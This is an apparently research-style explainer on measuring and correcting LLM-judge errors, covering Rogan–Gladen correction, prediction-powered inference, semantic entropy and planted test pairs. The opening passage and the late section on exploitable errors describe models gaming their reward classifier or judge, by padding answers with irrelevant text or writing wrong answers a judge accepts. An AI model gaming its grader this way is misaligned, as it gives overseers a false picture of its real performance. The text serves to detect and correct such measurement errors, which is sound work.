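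The published examples contain a possible sign that the trained model exploits the classifier. A user asks for one online shop that sells leather wallets and says no explanation is needed. The original model answers "Amazon" four times. The trained model names Bellroy twice, each time with a different explanation of its merits. Asked for a number, it gives 53 twice, with different accounts of how it chose. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy responses meaningfully different, but a model exploiting the classifier might also repeat its choice and vary the text around it.

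But exploitation can't explain all of the results. In the three published examples of this kind, the trained model made three different choices in four attempts, while the original model made the same choice every time. The mathematics results are stronger evidence, because a rule-based checker graded the answers without using the diversity classifier. With the diversity reward, Qwen3 4B solved 26.9% of competition problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training. The share it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

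Li and colleagues report that the model clearly exploited only a cruder reward, which counted unusual word sequences. The model padded its solutions with irrelevant text, and its single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%. To check whether it also exploited the classifier, people could count the distinct choices in the *NoveltyBench* responses, ignoring the explanations. If that count rose much less than the published one, the classifier probably counted some equivalent responses as different.

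## Estimating judge error and correcting the score

People can estimate how often a judge errs by labeling a few hundred pairs, without checking every verdict. For some scores, these labels are also enough to remove the average effect of the judge's errors. The pairs that both people and the judge have classified form a *calibration set*. The people who label it need a stated standard for what counts as equivalent, or they may disagree about contested pairs.

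### Correcting a rate

On average, the share of pairs that a judge accepts is (1 − specificity) + J × the true share. Subtracting the first term and dividing by J gives the true share:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language model judges.

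Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a model's output pairs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. J is 0.75, and the true rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 0.667. A second model also has an observed rate of 0.70, but the judge's specificity on its outputs is only 0.70. J is then 0.65 and the true rate is 0.615. The two models have the same raw score, but their true rates are five points apart.

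The formula can also give impossible values. For the first model, an observed rate of 0.15 would give an estimated true rate of −0.067, because the judge should accept 20% of pairs even if none are equivalent. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one suggests that the error rates are wrong for these outputs.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from the observed rate and from both error rates. Let *o* be the observed rate over *n* independent verdicts, *a* the corrected rate, and *d* and *e* the numbers of truly different and truly equivalent pairs in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

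variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − a)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/d + a² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/e] / J²

With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled pairs of each kind, the first model's corrected rate is 0.667 ± 0.064 at the 95% level. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 0.70 ± 0.028, which is less than half as wide and just excludes 0.667. Unlimited verdicts would narrow the corrected interval only to ± 0.052, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

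For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate. In their simulation of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates. The formula requires independent verdicts, but verdicts on pairs that share an output are not independent. For a consistency score, it is safer to repeatedly resample whole prompts at random and measure how much the corrected score varies.

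A researcher can sometimes choose how many labels to spend on each kind of pair. When both error rates are low, the best ratio of different to equivalent pairs is roughly

d/e = (1/o − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the first model this ratio is 0.86, so an equal split is nearly ideal. If the observed rate were 0.25, the ratio would be 6, and 200 labels should cover about 171 non-equivalent pairs and 29 equivalent ones. This would reduce the variance from the labels by about 40% compared with an equal split. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates.

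Nobody knows whether the two texts in a pair are equivalent until a person has labelled the pair, and using the judge's verdicts to choose which pairs to label would distort the estimated error rates. For example, if people labelled only the pairs that the judge accepted, its sensitivity would always appear to be 1.

People could also label a random sample and ignore the judge. With 200 labels, this would estimate the first model's rate to within 0.065, almost the same margin as the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and J is below about 0.71, human labels alone give a lower-variance estimate, even when the judge's verdicts are unlimited. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the judge helps when the true rate is between about 0.06 and 0.94. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the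 better of two responses, was good enough to help. Good answer matchers are much more accurate than those judges, so they can reduce the number of human labels needed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen uses the calibration set only to measure the judge's errors. But if the set is a random sample of the model's own outputs, the share of equivalent pairs in it also estimates the true rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses this information. It subtracts the human average from the judge's average on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs.

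Suppose people label 300 random pairs and call 200 equivalent. The judge accepts 190 of these and 20 of the other 100, for a total of 210. It therefore overestimates the equivalence rate by 10/300, or 0.033. If it accepts 70% of the unlabelled pairs, the PPI estimate is 0.70 − 0.033 = 0.667.

A later version, PPI++, uses the judge only as much as its accuracy justifies:

estimate = human rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

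Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 removes the judge's influence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach. Ordinary PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest of the three unless the judge is perfect. The table applies the paper's formulas to the first model, with 1,000 unlabelled pairs and 200 randomly chosen labelled ones.

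| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.065 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 0.066 |
| PPI | ± 0.052 |
| PPI++ | ± 0.046 |

The difference grows as the judge gets worse. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with people labelling 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27–0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76–0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which is almost uninformative for a rate that must lie between 0 and 1. The judges' J was only 0.14–0.46, so the gap should be much smaller for a good judge of equivalence.

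On two benchmarks in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), ordinary PPI with raw judge scores did considerably worse than using human labels alone. Rescaling the scores to match the human labels removed most of the loss.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the labelled and unlabelled outputs have different true rates. Suppose a researcher measures the judge's errors on one model, then uses the judge on a new model with a true rate of 0.30. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the observed rate is 0.425. Rogan–Gladen recovers 0.30, but PPI subtracts the difference of 0.033 measured on the first model and gives 0.39.

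### Error rates borrowed from another model

Given this advantage, one could save labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and using them to correct every later model's score. Fiedler (2026) raises two objections to this approach in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

The first problem is that the variance grows as 1/J², which multiplies it by 1.8 when J is 0.75, by 11 when J is 0.3 and by 100 when J is 0.1. PPI++ doesn't have this problem when it uses labels from the model under test, because the best λ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse.

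The second objection is that a judge may have different error rates on different models. When a correction uses another model's rates, the resulting bias is

bias = [a × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − a) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

Here *a* is the true rate of the model under test. In the earlier example, correcting the second model's score with the first model's error rates gives a bias of 0.385 × 0.10 / 0.75, or 0.051. The second model's corrected rate becomes 0.667 instead of 0.615, and the two models appear equal.

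In Fiedler's simulations, one model's true accuracy was five points higher than the other's, and J was 0.3 for the weaker model. The bias from borrowed error rates increased with the difference in J between the models. When the difference reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one. PPI++, with labels from each model, stayed fairly stable.

Fiedler found the same problem in real data from MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but not their final answers or a reference, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

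| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates, twice the labels | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, same number of labels as with Qwen's rates | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, correcting with borrowed error rates turned Gemma's true lead of nearly five points into a deficit of 33, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed most of the bias but gave an interval from −64 to +53. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval, from 6 to 24, lay entirely above the true lead. PPI++ relies mostly on human labels when a judge is this poor, so the labelled questions probably happened to favour Gemma.

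The mathematics result shows that a judge's error rates on two models can differ enough to matter even when a test doesn't detect the difference. J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero, but the comparison corrected with shared rates was still wrong with high confidence. A judge that compares answers with a reference usually has a much higher J, so the same mismatch would do less harm, but its error rates could still differ between a long-winded model and a terse one.

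Fiedler advises researchers to report the correction method and the source of the labels. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, with an interval for each estimate. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

A judge's error rates can also differ across one model's outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and combining the results. This could remove a length bias from an accuracy figure, but every extra group needs its own labels.

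### Why an entropy needs more than a corrected rate

Even a perfectly corrected rate of equivalent pairs determines neither the entropy nor the number of groups. For example, twelve answers split into two groups of six contain 30 equivalent pairs out of 66, and so do twelve answers split into groups of eight, two and two. The entropy is 0.693 in the first case and 0.868 in the second.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, show how comparisons among more than two answers can provide the missing information:

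1. Write each verdict as 1 for "equivalent" or 0 for "different", subtract (1 − specificity), and divide by J. For the first judge above, the two verdicts become 1.07 and −0.27. The new values average 1 over equivalent pairs and 0 over different ones.
2. For three answers A, B and C, multiply the value for A and B by the value for B and C. The average product estimates the probability that three answers share a meaning. Larger sets of answers give the probabilities for four, five and so on.
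3. Find the shares of each meaning that best fit these probabilities, and calculate the entropy from the shares.

The two cases above differ in the probability that three answers share a meaning, which is 0.25 if two meanings are equally common and 0.31 if three meanings have shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. But products of noisy values are even noisier. With a weak judge and up to five possible meanings, halving J roughly triples the number of answers needed for the same worst-case error.

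The method also assumes that the judge's errors are independent and equally likely for every meaning. If one meaning usually appears in short answers and another in long ones, the judge may recognise the first more reliably. Correcting a verdict then requires knowing what the answers mean, which is what the judge is used to determine.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, give an example with three meanings. The gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false merge rate is two times as large for the second meaning as for the first, and four times as large for the third as for the first. One model gives the meanings 51%, 45% and 4% of the time, and another 63%, 13% and 24%. The models' entropies are 0.838 and 0.896, but their averages from step 2 are the same for sets of two, three or four answers, so telling them apart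 requires larger sets. False merge rates that depend on the pair cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that about three-quarters of a random sample of such judges allowed two models with different entropies to look the same in comparisons of up to four answers.

These results concern weak judges and large samples. With ten answers and a good judge, it is more practical to measure the error in the final score directly.

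### Labelling whole groupings

PPI can correct the average of any number that people and the judge can both produce, including an entropy or a group count. To correct the average entropy, people sort all the sampled answers to some randomly chosen questions into groups by meaning, and the researcher calculates the entropy from those groups. Suppose the judge's average entropy is 0.60 on the unlabelled questions. On 50 labelled questions, the average is 0.62 from the judge's groups and 0.54 from the human groups. The difference is 0.08, so the corrected average is 0.60 − 0.08, or 0.52.

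Comparing the human and judge entropies works whatever the pattern of the judge's errors, because the difference includes their full effect on the score. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, labelling 50 questions gives the correction to within ±0.055, and labelling 200 gives it to within ±0.028. Sorting each question's answers into groups by meaning takes far fewer decisions than labelling every pair, and identical answers need no extra work.

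The correction applies to the average and leaves the entropies of individual questions unchanged, so a system that warns users when entropy exceeds a threshold will still give the same false alarms.

### Simulating the judge's errors

A researcher whose only labelled data are pairs can use simulation to estimate how the judge's errors would affect the entropy. The simulation starts from groupings that people consider correct, changes verdicts at random according to the estimated error rates, and runs the usual grouping algorithm on the result. Repeating this many times shows how far the score moves on average and how much it varies.

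Simulation can also show whether an observed score is more likely to come from judge error or real disagreement. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and makes no false merges. Ten answers with one meaning appear as groups of nine and one about 30% of the time, and a true nine-to-one split appears correctly about 66% of the time. If 80% of questions truly have one meaning and 10% have a nine-to-one split, an observed nine-to-one split is 3.6 times as likely to come from judge error as from real disagreement.

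The simulation should include the uncertainty in the error rates. If a judge accepts 95 of 100 equivalent pairs, its true sensitivity is plausibly anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. The probability that it keeps ten equivalent answers together then ranges from 35% to 83%. A calibration set large enough to correct a rate may therefore be too small to correct an entropy.

The simulated errors must also follow the same pattern as the real ones, because a judge that never distinguishes "KRAS G12C" from "KRAS G12D" distorts the entropy far more than one that occasionally confuses them at random. Researchers can approximate this pattern by estimating separate error rates for different kinds of pairs and by having the simulation repeat the same error whenever the same two wordings are compared.

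### A second judge and planted pairs

Rerunning the metric with a different judge can reveal errors without human labels. If two judges disagree on 10% of pairs, their error rates must add up to at least 10%. Agreement is less informative, since even a panel of judges can share mistakes. Human labels therefore help most when they cover both the pairs on which judges disagree and those on which they agree. Suppose two judges disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs. People could label all 100, plus a random 100 of the other 900. If the judges are wrong on three of the random 100, they probably share about 27 errors among the 900.

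*Planted pairs* are pairs of answers already known to be equivalent or different, which a researcher adds to the judge's usual inputs. Rewording an answer creates an equivalent pair, and changing its key fact creates a different one. Graded answers can also supply pairs. In the training data of Hoche and colleagues, two correct answers form an equivalent pair, and a correct and an incorrect answer form a different one. For questions with only one right answer, this method provides planted pairs with almost no extra work. However, it provides no pairs of two wrong answers, which are common when a model is guessing.

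Planted pairs are good for testing whether a judge has a particular weakness, such as failing to notice negations, swapped names or medical terms that the measured model mixes up. If a judge makes no mistakes on 60 planted pairs of one kind, its error rate on such pairs is probably below 5%. These error rates should be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula only if the planted pairs are about as difficult as the real ones.

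### Which remedy suits which error

Correcting an average does not remove a mutual bias from an AUROC. When a grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, a researcher can recover the true AUROC by subtracting 0.5 from the measured AUROC, dividing by (p + n − 1), and adding 0.5 back, where p is the share of passed answers that were graded correctly and n is the same share for failed answers. But in the earlier example with eight answers, the grader failed both long right answers, which raised the AUROC of length from 0.50 to 0.83. With p = 1 and n = 0.67, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.33/0.67 = 1, even though the true AUROC is 0.50.

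The safest solution is to calculate the AUROC from human grades, although this takes more grades than correcting a rate does. If the AUROC is 0.75 and half of the answers are wrong, 100 grades give a margin of error of about ±0.10, and 400 give about ±0.05.

If a model learns to exploit a judge's errors during training, a calibration set labelled before training becomes out of date. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and a model gets half of its answers right. During training, the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, and specificity falls to 0.60. The observed accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.675, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 0.69, although the model has not improved. The correction needs new labels on the trained model's outputs. Between rounds of labelling, a researcher can change a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the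 explanation around an answer, and check whether the verdict changes. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites work by Akter and colleagues that uses tests of this kind to detect models gaming their judges.

In the table, a remedy "detects" an error if it can reveal the error and "corrects" it if it can also remove its effect on the final score. The label counts are rough guides based on the examples above.

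| Remedy | Random error | Mutual bias in an AUROC | Shared error | Exploitable error | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Corrects a rate | Neither | Corrects a rate, if the labels come from the measured model | Corrects a rate, with new labels after training | About 200 pairs, for each model if error rates differ |
| PPI++ | Corrects an average | Neither | Corrects an average | Corrects an average, with new labels after training | About 200 random pairs for each model |
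| Labelling whole groupings | Corrects an average entropy or group count | Detects and corrects, if people also grade the answers | Corrects an average | Corrects an average, with new labels after training | 50–200 questions with all their answers, and about 400 grades for an AUROC |
| Simulating errors | Corrects approximately | Detects, if the simulated errors depend on length or another common cause | Neither, unless the simulation includes it | Neither | None beyond the calibration set |
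| A different judge | Detects | Detects, if the new judge lacks the bias | Neither | Often detects | None |
| Planted pairs | Detects | Detects, if the pairs vary in length but not in meaning | Detects for the planted terms | Detects known weaknesses | Few, but specialists for technical terms |

The entries for shared error assume that the people who label the pairs know the relevant distinctions. If they don't, they will mark the judge's false merges as correct, and every correction based on the calibration set will leave those errors in the score.
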